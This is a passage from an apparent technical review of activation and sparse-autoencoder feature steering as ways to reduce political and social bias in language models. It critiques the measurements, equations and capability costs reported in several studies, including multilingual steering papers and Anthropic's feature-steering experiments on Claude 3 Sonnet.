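- 0.4 if it contains no grammatical sentence.

The penalty for long answers can hardly ever apply, because 100 tokens come to fewer than 200 words. The other checks catch a model that repeats one phrase, but they miss nearly every other failure. The reply "This is a complicated question, and reasonable people hold very different views about it" has 14 distinct words in one grammatical sentence, so its quality score is 1. It has no keywords, so its bias score is 0. A model that gave this reply to every prompt would get perfect scores on both measures but be useless. Invented quotations, which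 Tam found in steered text, would also pass the checks.

Steered answers in Urdu and Punjabi averaged about 0.85 to 0.9. Since the smallest realistic penalty is 0.3, as many as a third to a half of those answers may have been very short or repetitive. The paper also reports that the ensemble lowered quality for Mistral and for economic prompts in Punjabi.

### The Urdu results

A separate table gives scores for Urdu before and after steering.

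| Model | Economic, before | Economic, after | Social, before | Social, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.23 | 0.2 |

Keyword scores cannot exceed 1, so these figures must come from something else, probably the paper's other measure, a stance classifier whose labels run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Strong labels are worth 10 points in either direction and moderate ones 5, multiplied by the classifier's confidence. This is a better measure than keywords because it accounts for the answer's argument.

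All four scores move closer to zero, but from opposite sides. The published rule always adds the vector with a positive strength, and the researchers had oriented every vector toward the same side. Both models should therefore have moved in the same direction, but Mistral's economic score fell by 2.5 and DeepSeek's rose by 1.0. The researchers may have chosen the sign separately for each model without reporting it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports trying both signs on a development set and keeping the one that works. Alternatively, steering may have made the answers less emphatic, which would bring both models' scores toward zero without moving either model along a left-right axis.

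### Aligning 33 languages to English

The second paper starts by observing that a model's leaning changes with the language of the prompt. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured the size of this effect. It had 11 models write a case for each topic, a case against it and several passages in response to a neutral request, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two cases. Terms involving language accounted for 62% of the systematic variance in that position, and terms involving the model accounted for 12%. A control vector calibrated in one language may therefore be wrong for another.

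Nadeem, Agrima and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, propose a remedy that they call cross-lingual alignment steering. It has three steps.

First, an orthogonal transformation aligns each language's activations with the English ones. It can rotate or mirror the activations but leaves all distances between them unchanged. For example, if the left-right direction were (1, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Urdu, a quarter turn would line them up, and one steering vector could then work for both languages.

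Second, they compute a shared control vector by averaging, over all languages, the difference between neutral and biased activations:

*v* = average of (*h*neutral − *h*biased).

Third, they apply it at each token, with a strength γ that falls as the model becomes less certain:

*h*′ = *h* − γ*v*, where γ = γmax(1 − *u*).

Here *u* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over *K* possible next tokens. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if all *K* are equally likely. The method is meant to correct confident, one-sided answers strongly and uncertain ones only slightly.

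As printed, the second and third steps move the biased activation away from neutral. Suppose that in the toy model the biased activation is 3 and the neutral one is 2. Then *v* = 2 − 3 = −1, and subtracting *v* with γ = 1 moves the biased activation from 3 to 4. The paper describes a nudge toward neutral, and the reported scores did shrink, so the most likely explanation is a misprint in one of the equations. The paper doesn't link to any code that would confirm this.

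Adapting the strength may also have less effect than intended. Suppose *K* is the whole vocabulary, which is 32,000 tokens for Mistral 7B. A model split evenly between two words such as "support" and "oppose" then has *u* = log 2/log 32,000, or about 0.07, so the strength falls by only 7% even though the model is undecided. Nadeem and colleagues note that confidence about the next word may not correspond to confidence about politics.

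### Two-thirds less in every language

The main results are average stance scores on the 62 statements in 32 languages, apparently for the DeepSeek model. Negative scores mean left or libertarian, and positive ones mean right or authoritarian.

| Language | Before | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 2.621 | 0.904 | 34% |
| Xhosa | 2.021 | 0.731 | 36% |
| Vietnamese | 0.066 | 0.021 | 32% |
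| Spanish | −0.032 | −0.014 | 44% |
| English | −1.098 | −0.366 | 33% |
| Portuguese | −2.492 | −0.781 | 31% |

After steering, the average distance from zero across all 32 languages fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The number of languages with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero fell from 14 to 7.

A single left-right vector seems unlikely to do this, because a push to the right would move Portuguese toward zero and Zulu farther from it. A vector that runs from opinionated to noncommittal text could shrink both leanings, because hedging weakens a stance on either side. That would be a gain by the withholding standard if the answers still explained the dispute, but it would not mean that the model's political position had moved.

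The results are also strangely regular. Every language's score kept its sign and ended at between 31% and 44% of its original value, even in Spanish, where the confidence interval after steering runs from −0.548 to 0.517. With intervals that wide, one would expect several of the scores that started near zero to change sign or move further from zero by chance. Using the same statements before and after steering removes some of this noise. But if steering had cut every statement's score to about a third, the intervals would also have shrunk to about a third of their original width, and they shrank only to between a half and two-thirds. The paper does not comment on this pattern. Until somebody else reruns the experiment, the figure of a two-thirds reduction in leaning deserves little weight.

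The scale is also in some doubt. It starts from how strongly an answer agrees with a statement, and the paper does not explain how it converts agreement into left or right. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counted 36 right-coded statements in the Political Compass Test and only 20 left-coded ones, so a model that tends to agree with everything scores to the right. Several of the highest scores are for southern African languages such as Zulu, Xhosa and Tsonga. A 7-billion-parameter model probably knows these languages poorly and may agree with statements it hardly understands.

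Nadeem and colleagues also report that alignment reduced leaning more evenly than the earlier ensemble, especially in Asian languages. In this paper the ensemble beats single vectors on both axes, whereas in the first paper it did almost nothing on economic prompts. They do not explain the change.

They acknowledge several other limits. The experiments used only small models, automated quality scores and a single two-axis questionnaire. Using English as the reference may also carry English-language leanings into the other languages, and the next study gives some reason to take that last risk seriously.

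### A separate test on Llama

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. Nearly all the models gave strongly libertarian-left answers when prompted in English, but their answers were often closer to the centre in Turkish and Slovenian. If the same holds for other models, English is a poor neutral reference.

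The researchers then steered Llama 3.1 8B toward the left and toward the right. They took 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, found the attention heads that best told them apart, and added the difference of means at 256 of the model's 1,024 heads, with Li's scaling and a strength of 25. To address the problem Röttger's team had identified, they repeated the test with 11 wordings of the prompt, and the scores moved toward the intended side under all of them. Vectors made from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

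This is better evidence than the keyword counts that a control vector can shift a political score more than a change of wording does. Nobody tried to bring the model to the centre, so it doesn't show that this can be done. A steering strength between the two extremes might bring the average score to the centre, but strong leanings on separate issues could still be cancelling out.

A forced-choice score can change for reasons other than a shift in political leaning. Because the test has more right-coded statements than left-coded ones, a vector that only made Llama agree more often would move its score to the right. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) changes the labels and order of the answer options while keeping the intervention fixed, and finds that steering sometimes follows an option's label instead of its meaning. Gurgurov's vectors are less likely to have this problem because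 they came from ordinary text, not multiple-choice answers, but renumbering the four options would have been an easy check.

Steering also made many answers unusable outside English. On a 62-statement test, pushing left at a strength of 25 raised the average number of irrelevant or refused answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, and pushing right raised it in Romanian from 2.9 to 25.6. The average in English never exceeded 1.4. These losses would matter even more when steering toward the centre. If the scoring software gives unusable answers zero points, a model that answers nothing scores near the middle of the compass, so a control vector that broke the model would look like one that made it neutral.

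## What does feature steering do to political answers?

The control vectors in the last section came from texts already sorted by political side. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Tam used to break activations into features, doesn't need sorted texts. Researchers can search its dictionary for features that seem political and steer the model with them. In 2024, Anthropic used this method to move a model's answers on abortion by about 50 percentage points. It is much less clear whether the method made the model more neutral.

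### A dictionary built without labels

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of numbers, one for each feature and most of them zero. The decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the activation:

*a* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Here *W*, *b* and *c* are learned, σ sets small values to zero, *a*₁ is how active the first feature is, and *d*₁ is that feature's direction. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe in *Steering LLMs?*, training makes this total as small as possible:

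|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (number of active features).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also 2 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one that uses a single feature. If the second penalty is too weak, the features explain very little. In one autoencoder in *The Amplifying Mirror*, more than 27,000 of the 32,768 features were active on the average activation. The paper's results come from a design that allows only 64 active features.

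Training doesn't specify what a feature should represent, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They run a large collection of text through the model, find the passages on which a feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. The label therefore depends on the collection. For example, Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that was active on mentions of heart-valve replacements in hospital records.

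A feature's label also describes the text that activates the feature, which may differ from the text the model writes when someone turns the feature up. For example, a feature labeled "left-wing politics" could be active on both a socialist manifesto and an attack on socialism.

There are two common ways to turn a feature up or down. One adds a multiple of its direction to the activation, just as with a control vector. The other, clamping, sets the feature's activity to a chosen value *k*, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The reconstruction errors cancel, which leaves

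*h*′ = *h* + (*k* − *a*₁)*d*₁.

Clamping a feature to zero changes the model's activations only where the feature is active, while ablating a left-right direction changes every activation that has a nonzero component along it.

A control vector made from left-wing and right-wing texts can steer a model toward either side. A feature has no built-in opposite, so turning down a feature for left-wing politics might make the model mention the left less without making it argue for the right. Training the autoencoder takes computation, but its dictionary may contain concepts for which nobody had thought to write pairs of texts. Researchers can also combine the two methods. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) uses an autoencoder to clean up a control vector, though the paper's sample political outputs ramble badly.

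### Twenty-nine features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first large quantitative test of feature steering against bias. Esin Durmus and 15 colleagues worked with Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, and a dictionary of 34 million features. They picked 29, most related to social bias or politics, such as age stereotypes, opposition to abortion and political neutrality. A few, including one for Asian food, had no obvious connection to either. The researchers added each feature's direction at strengths, called steering factors, from −20 to 20, and sampled ten answers to each multiple-choice question.

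The researchers first looked for the range of steering strengths in which the model still worked. On MMLU, which has exam questions from many academic subjects, accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, gave a similar result. The researchers had not expected such different features to share a range. They used this range for all the bias tests.

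However, exam scores can miss changes in the text. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives the example of a model asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "she" and some with "he". With a "gender bias awareness" feature set to 5, still inside the safe range, it wrote "she" and added a short lecture on the history of nursing. At 12, it ignored the nurse and wrote about women in elementary teaching.

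A language model wrote the questions for the political tests, which asked for opinions on abortion and immigration. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the share of anti-abortion or anti-immigration answers as its steering factor rose from −5 to 5. A dash means the post gives no figure.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
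| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | – | +3.9 |
| Discrimination awareness | – | −25 |

On abortion, the pro-life and left-wing features shifted the model's answers in the directions their labels suggest. The effects are large, but the table combines the effects of turning a feature up and turning it down, so a developer who only turns a feature up from the unsteered model would get just part of them.

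On immigration questions, the pro-life feature moved answers more than five times as far as the feature about immigrants taking jobs, even though the pro-life feature did not seem to be active on text about immigration. Anthropic suggests that the model's concepts are correlated. That would fit Kim's probes, which could learn a single left-right scale from legislators whose views on different issues go together. Alternatively, the jobs feature may be active both when people claim that immigrants take jobs and when they rebut that claim, so that turning it up pushes answers in no particular direction.

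Either way, a developer who used the pro-life feature to correct a liberal lean on abortion would also make the model less favourable to immigration, and would miss this off-target effect if they tested only abortion questions.

### Is 50% neutral?

Steering with the political neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. The post treats 50% as a sign of neutrality on the issue, but forced-choice answers cannot establish that the model is neutral.

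Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. One picks at random every time. The other gives the anti-abortion answer all ten times on half of the questions and the opposite answer all ten times on the rest. Both give the anti-abortion answer about half the time, but only the second takes a firm position on each question. A model that always chose the first option would also get this result if the options were in a balanced order. Telling these models apart would require knowing how often the ten answers to the same question agreed.

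Some figures in the appendix make it a serious possibility that the model was indifferent between the answers. The researchers also gave the model written instructions to hold various views on immigration, then asked it about abortion, which the instructions didn't mention. It chose the anti-abortion answer 50.65% of the time when told to take a balanced view of immigration, 51.85% when told to be cautious about it, and 51.0% when told to oppose it strongly. The irrelevant instructions seem to have left the model choosing almost at random, though a less likely explanation is that an opponent of immigration has mixed views on abortion. The neutrality feature may have had the same effect, especially since the software steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered.

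Random answers would also explain why the feature moved immigration answers in the conservative direction. If a model chooses the conservative answer less than half the time, making its choices more random raises the share of conservative answers. The same feature would appear to push a right-leaning model to the left. Hedging could have produced the same pattern in the experiment with 33 languages.

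A balanced model also might not give the anti-immigration answer 50% of the time. When instructed to take a balanced view of immigration, the model gave that answer only 24.2% of the time. The instruction may have failed to remove a liberal lean. But the instruction described someone who supports regulated legal immigration and border security, and such a person might reject most anti-immigration statements if they are harsh enough.

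A model without an opinion might not score 50%. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) removed the evidence from prompts and found that models still favored some answer categories over others. Tests of bias still commonly treat 50% as unbiased. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), for example, uses it as the ideal score on a benchmark of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

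### Lower bias scores, or more "unknown" answers?

The most encouraging results in Anthropic's experiment concern social bias, measured with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). Each BBQ item describes a situation involving people from different groups and asks a question about them. Some items are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown", while others include the facts needed to answer (*Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, 2026). The bias score runs from −100% to 100%, and 0% means that the errors favour neither the stereotype nor its opposite.

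Steering with the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to lower the scores on all nine kinds of bias in the benchmark. With the multiple-perspectives feature at a steering factor of 5, the overall bias score fell by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. This feature preserved accuracy on the benchmark, while the neutrality feature may have slightly reduced it.

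The neutrality feature could produce its results by making the model more likely to answer "unknown". That would lower bias on the ambiguous items, where "unknown" is correct, and reduce accuracy on the others. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports this trade-off for prompts that asked models to avoid bias, with accuracy rising on ambiguous items and dropping sharply on those with a clear answer. The multiple-perspectives feature seems to avoid the trade-off, since accuracy held up. Anthropic's political results include no comparable check because the opinion questions have no correct answers.

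Another feature, "gender bias awareness", increased measured bias despite its name. Turning it from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The researchers point out that their automatic labels identify a feature's topic but not the direction of its effect, and that emphasising gender may have made the model rely on it more.

### Comparison with written instructions

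Durmus and colleagues also tried to produce the same shifts by prompting. For each topic they wrote five instructions telling the model what to believe. The table gives the percentage of conservative answers on both topics.

| Instruction | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05 | 40.85 |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8 | 16.3 |
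| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0 | 51.45 |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05 | 48.45 |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65 | 24.2 |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85 | 51.9 |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0 | 55.2 |

Instructions moved the answers at least as far as features did, and they also affected answers on the other topic. When the instructions expressed views only on abortion, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.45%, a wider range than the pro-life feature produced. The effects of instructions weren't entirely predictable either. The strongest anti-abortion instruction produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the milder one, and the strongest instruction in favour of abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration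 answers than its milder version.

The researchers conclude that neither method is clearly better. The comparison was small, and it asked the model to adopt opinions, whereas a developer trying to reduce leaning would ask it to be fair. Still, instructing the model to have mixed feelings about abortion brought it to 46.5%, about as close to the midpoint as the neutrality feature did, and did not require training an autoencoder.

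Anthropic acknowledges other limits. The study covered 29 features out of millions, used only multiple-choice tests, and did not compare feature steering with control vectors. Its results were also noisy because it took ten samples per question. Anthropic suspected that adding a direction can produce internal states unlike any the model normally has, and proposed less intrusive rules, such as changing one feature only when another is active. It concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

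### Choosing features by their effects

Anthropic's team chose features by the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, showed why this can fail. For 100 features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models, they listed the tokens that each feature's direction most resembles. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the feature is turned up strongly on the neutral opening "In my experience,".

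Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Those with high input scores were mostly in the early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in the late ones. One feature that was active on the word "primary" had almost no effect until the researchers turned it up so far that the model kept repeating "school". Another, related to hair, had an input score of zero, but steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Anthropic's feature about immigrants taking jobs may also have detected its topic well but had little influence on answers.

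Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on AxBench, a steering benchmark with a scale from 0 to 2, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange forums, including one about politics, and kept the features that best predicted a tag. On several forums, these features steered about as well as small trained weight matrices, though not as well as prompting. Leaving out the output score made little difference, which suggests that an accurate label may be enough. But the method relies on tagged posts for its labels, which removes much of the difference between an autoencoder and a control vector.

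Both studies measured whether steered answers mentioned a topic, such as baseball, while remaining fluent and relevant. Changing a stance is a different task, since a model could mention immigration in every answer without becoming more or less favourable to it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

### Effects that change with strength

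Even a well-chosen feature may have different effects at different strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose label described disclaimers about being an AI. Steering moderately against it reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, but also raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. There was no sign of this second effect in the label. Testing a political feature at one strength would similarly provide little information about its effects at another.

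They also found that the usual checks for broken text can miss serious damage. When they turned up a similar feature in Qwen3 1.7B, a standard detector of loops and very short answers flagged none of the 96 outputs, but only 12 passed a stricter test for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. The quality score in *Steering Towards Fairness* relied on similar checks of length and repetition.

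Steering several features at once can cause damage that steering any one of them does not. Turning down any one of three Qwen features related to philosophy and self-description left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Turning down all three at the same setting produced a recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Five other sets of three features, matched for total strength, never produced those codes, though they often damaged the text in other ways. If political leaning occupies several dimensions, as Tam suspects, a developer may well want to turn down several features together, and would then have to test the combination on subjects unrelated to politics.

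Multiple-choice answers can respond to steering just as irregularly. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered features at three increasing strengths and measured the change in the margin between answer options. The change grew steadily in 51.8% of cases for features the researchers had selected, not much more than the 46.6% for randomly chosen active features.

Developers may be able to identify and avoid some of the worst features before steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how many other features in a later layer changed with it (its side effects). Statistics calculated before any steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbours', partly predicted both. In Llama 3.1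 8B, choosing features by these predictions reduced side effects but did not make the intended effects more consistent, while in the tiny Pythia 70M it reliably improved only consistency. A developer would need to repeat the analysis for each model, and side effects on internal features are only a rough guide to side effects on opinions.

### From simple tests to realistic tasks

The closest later test of feature steering against bias concerns race. Ahsan and Wallace looked for features in two Gemma 2 models that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black. The most predictive feature in each model was active on "African American", but also on words such as "cocaine". When they turned this feature up in the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of patients the model judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 80 percentage points. Turning up a feature for white patients raised the share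 by 9 points. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

The researchers then tried removing the feature. They asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, counted how many were Black, and compared the effect of removing the feature with that of telling the models to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | No intervention | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
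| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Feature steering clearly beat prompting here, but prompting did better when the models judged real hospital notes, or decided whether a patient in a written case should get pain medication, with only the stated race changed. Removing every race-related feature the researchers could find, seven in one model and nine in the other, changed the margin between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five tests and shrank slightly in two. A simple instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

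Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may rely on a few features for race in a simple task, while in a complex task race is mixed up with medical concepts that the model needs. Political leaning could easily behave the same way. A feature for left-wing ideology can change the model's answer to a forced-choice question about abortion, but the slant of a long answer about rent control may come from which studies and consequences the model mentions. The features behind those choices might represent housing shortages or landlords' costs, and removing them would also remove what the model knows about housing.

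## Does steering cost general capability?

Steering that makes a model's political answers more balanced could also make it worse at arithmetic, coding or recalling facts. The claim that steering does not reduce general capability can refer to weak steering, to steering strong enough to remove the leaning, or to a steered model's performance on long tasks. Researchers have tested weak steering most and long tasks least, and they have seldom used a political control vector in any of these tests.

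### Why steering could do damage

Training fits each layer's weights to the activations that earlier layers normally produce, so adding a large vector gives later layers inputs unlike any in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models normal activations as lying near a curved surface. Steering moves them in a straight line, which must eventually leave that surface, and the paper assumes that capability falls as the steering gets stronger. This assumption fits the results from Kim's team, whose steered essays broke down beyond a strength of 30.

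Whether a steering vector is large depends on the length of the activation it is added to. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) measured the average activation length at one middle layer in each of four models. The last column compares a vector of length 5 with each average.

| Model | Average activation length | Vector of length 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 48% |
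| Qwen 2.5 7B | 267.1 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | 1.2% |

Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Adding such a vector would turn Llama's activation by about 28 degrees and Qwen's by about 1 degree. A steering strength therefore means little on its own. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by stating strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

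*h*′ = *h* + α|*h*|*v*.

On this scale, Tam's steering strengths ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. Nadeem's first study added a vector of length one, which is about 0.1 in Mistral 7B if the activations in the study's version of the model are about as long as those in the table.

Steering can harm a model not only through changes in length but also because directions for different concepts overlap. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) kept an activation's length and its position along the target concept fixed and rotated only the remainder. The model still got worse at predicting text. Random rotations did the least harm, rotations toward directions taken from related datasets did more, and rotations toward the directions along which activations vary most did the most. A political vector that also contains some topic or style could therefore do more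 damage than a purer one of the same length.

Some of this damage may be avoidable. Attention weights earlier tokens by comparing the current token with a "key" for each. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) split a truthfulness vector for Llama 3.1 8B into a part that disturbs these comparisons and a part that mostly does not. Steering with the second part alone raised TruthfulQA scores by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for the full vector, and lowered scores on other tasks by only 6.0 points, compared with 29.1. This result is for one vector at one strength, and a political vector might not separate as well.

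The similarity between two directions only weakly predicts how steering one behaviour will affect another. *How Far Can You Steer?* steered one behaviour and measured another 1,176 times. The cosine similarity of the two directions had a correlation of 0.29 with the change in the measured behaviour, and its magnitude barely predicted the size of that change.

A steering vector applied at constant strength also acts on every token, political or not. If a developer leaves a political vector on while the model debugs a program, the vector alters thousands of activations without making the output more balanced.

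### Exam scores under gentle steering

Anthropic's test of Claude 3 Sonnet gives the most direct political evidence. It steered features that included political ones, and exam scores held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models on a related subject, moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as loyalty and fairness that political psychologists use to explain ideological differences. At the strengths used in the main experiments, no model lost more than 2.25 points on MMLU, the exam benchmark from the last section, and nine lost less than one point. Over the full range of strengths, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B lost up to 5.2 points, while the instruction-tuned version changed by at most a quarter of a point.

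Average scores can hide uneven losses across subjects. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logical form instead of their content. Scores on factual subjects fell sharply as steering strength increased, while scores on formal logic often held up better, as one would expect from a vector that suppresses content. For a political vector, the subjects to watch would be history, law and government.

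*Shifting Perspectives*, by Zara Siddique and three colleagues at Cardiff University, measured models' exam performance while steering them to reduce social bias. The paper's first version tested three models, using nine single vectors and the ensemble method that Nadeem's team borrowed. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent, with single-vector figures averaged over all nine vectors.

| Model | No steering | Single vectors | Ensemble |
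|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

Steering cannot have taught Llama new facts. The researchers scored the text each model generated, so the vector may have raised Llama's score by making the model state its choice in the expected form more often. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because steering made it use that form less often.

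The version published in March 2026 drops the ensemble method, so its title says "vectors" instead of "vector ensembles". It tests eight single vectors, only on Mistral, and leaves combining vectors for different biases to future work. The political ensemble is therefore modelled on a method that is not in the published version. In the published results, steering lowered Mistral's MMLU score from 50.7% to 46.8% and raised accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ by about 13 points. An instruction to avoid bias lowered the MMLU score to 34.4%, and fine-tuning on BBQ lowered it to 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

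MMLU can also miss damage altogether. Bhandari and Wade first steered only the last token of each question, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried. MMLU scores a single next-token prediction, so the vector had acted only once. When they steered every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to GSM8K, school math problems that a model solves in several written steps, with the vector acting at each step.

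### When other steering moves political views

In *SteeringSafety*, first released as *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer three small models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias. They then measured the behaviors they had not tried to change, including reasoning and political views. For political views, they asked each model to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion and counted the left-leaning choices.

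Average changes in reasoning stayed below 2 points, but political views moved much more. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination shifted them by as much as 25 points to the right or 28 points to the left. A vector against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B left and Llama 3.1 8B right. Neither vector was designed to affect politics, so a developer who has balanced a model politically would need to test its leaning again after adding a vector for something else.

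The reassuring result on reasoning comes mostly from gentle steering. In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. Without this filter, off-target effects often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. Steering also had a fairly weak effect on social bias. Even the successful interventions closed less than a fifth of the gap between the unsteered model and a perfect score.

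Their summary measure can also make a large political shift look small. It squares the change on each test, averages the squares and takes the square root. If one of ten test scores changes by 28 points and the others stay the same, the result is √(784/10), or about 9.

### A push strong enough to remove the leaning

A fair measure of cost compares a model before steering with the same model at the strength that does the job. Bhandari and Wade define it as

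cost = *C*(0) − *C*(α\*),

where *C*(α) is accuracy on a capability test at strength α, and α\* is the strength that produces a chosen amount of the intended effect. For politics, α\* would be the strength at which measured leaning reaches zero. The model should also be in the same format in both measurements, because compressing Mistral's weights to four bits lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering.

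The political control-vector experiments do not report how steering affected general capability. Kim's team checked whether essays were coherent, and both of Nadeem and colleagues' studies checked response quality, which in the first study meant little more than fluency. The closest to a political test is the steering experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model's exam scores held up at the strength where its neutrality feature brought anti-abortion answers to 50%, though those answers may have been random.

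*How Far Can You Steer?* shows how such a test could work. It increased and decreased seven non-political behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, it looked for the steering strength that had the greatest effect while keeping losses on three exams within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval had to stay within the limit. It then tested that strength, unchanged, on new questions.

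| Loss allowed | Cases with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The strict budget probably rejected some harmless settings, because the uncertainty from a sample of about 1,500 questions is large compared with one point. The effects on behaviour were more reliable than the exam scores. Across the chosen settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12 points on new questions. For scale, Claude's anti-abortion answers had to rise by 18 points to reach the midpoint.

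Steering that passed the three exams still weakened other abilities. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point budget, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Each case used only 64 problems, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average loss is hard to dismiss. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, and this decline grew with the length of the vector relative to the activation.

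### Why an uneven vector needs more strength

A control vector that works on average may have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Suppose that all 100 of a model's answers start one point left of centre. At strength 1, a vector moves 60 of them one point right, leaves 20 unchanged and moves 20 one point left. The average shift is 0.4 points to the right, so a developer needs strength 2.5 to bring the average to the centre, assuming that the effects grow in proportion. At that strength, 60 answers are 1.5 points right of centre, 20 are still one point left and 20 are 3.5 points left. None of the answers is balanced, even though the model has suffered the loss of capability that comes with strong steering.

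In practice, a steering vector's effect varies from one example to another. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined 40 datasets and counted the examples in each that moved opposite to the intended direction. The amount of variation within a dataset was somewhat similar across models, so the variation comes partly from the data.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in 36 sets of two-option questions given to Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering worked more reliably when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the resulting vector. Rewriting the training prompts in seven ways produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun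 concludes that a single direction is sometimes too simple to describe the behaviour.

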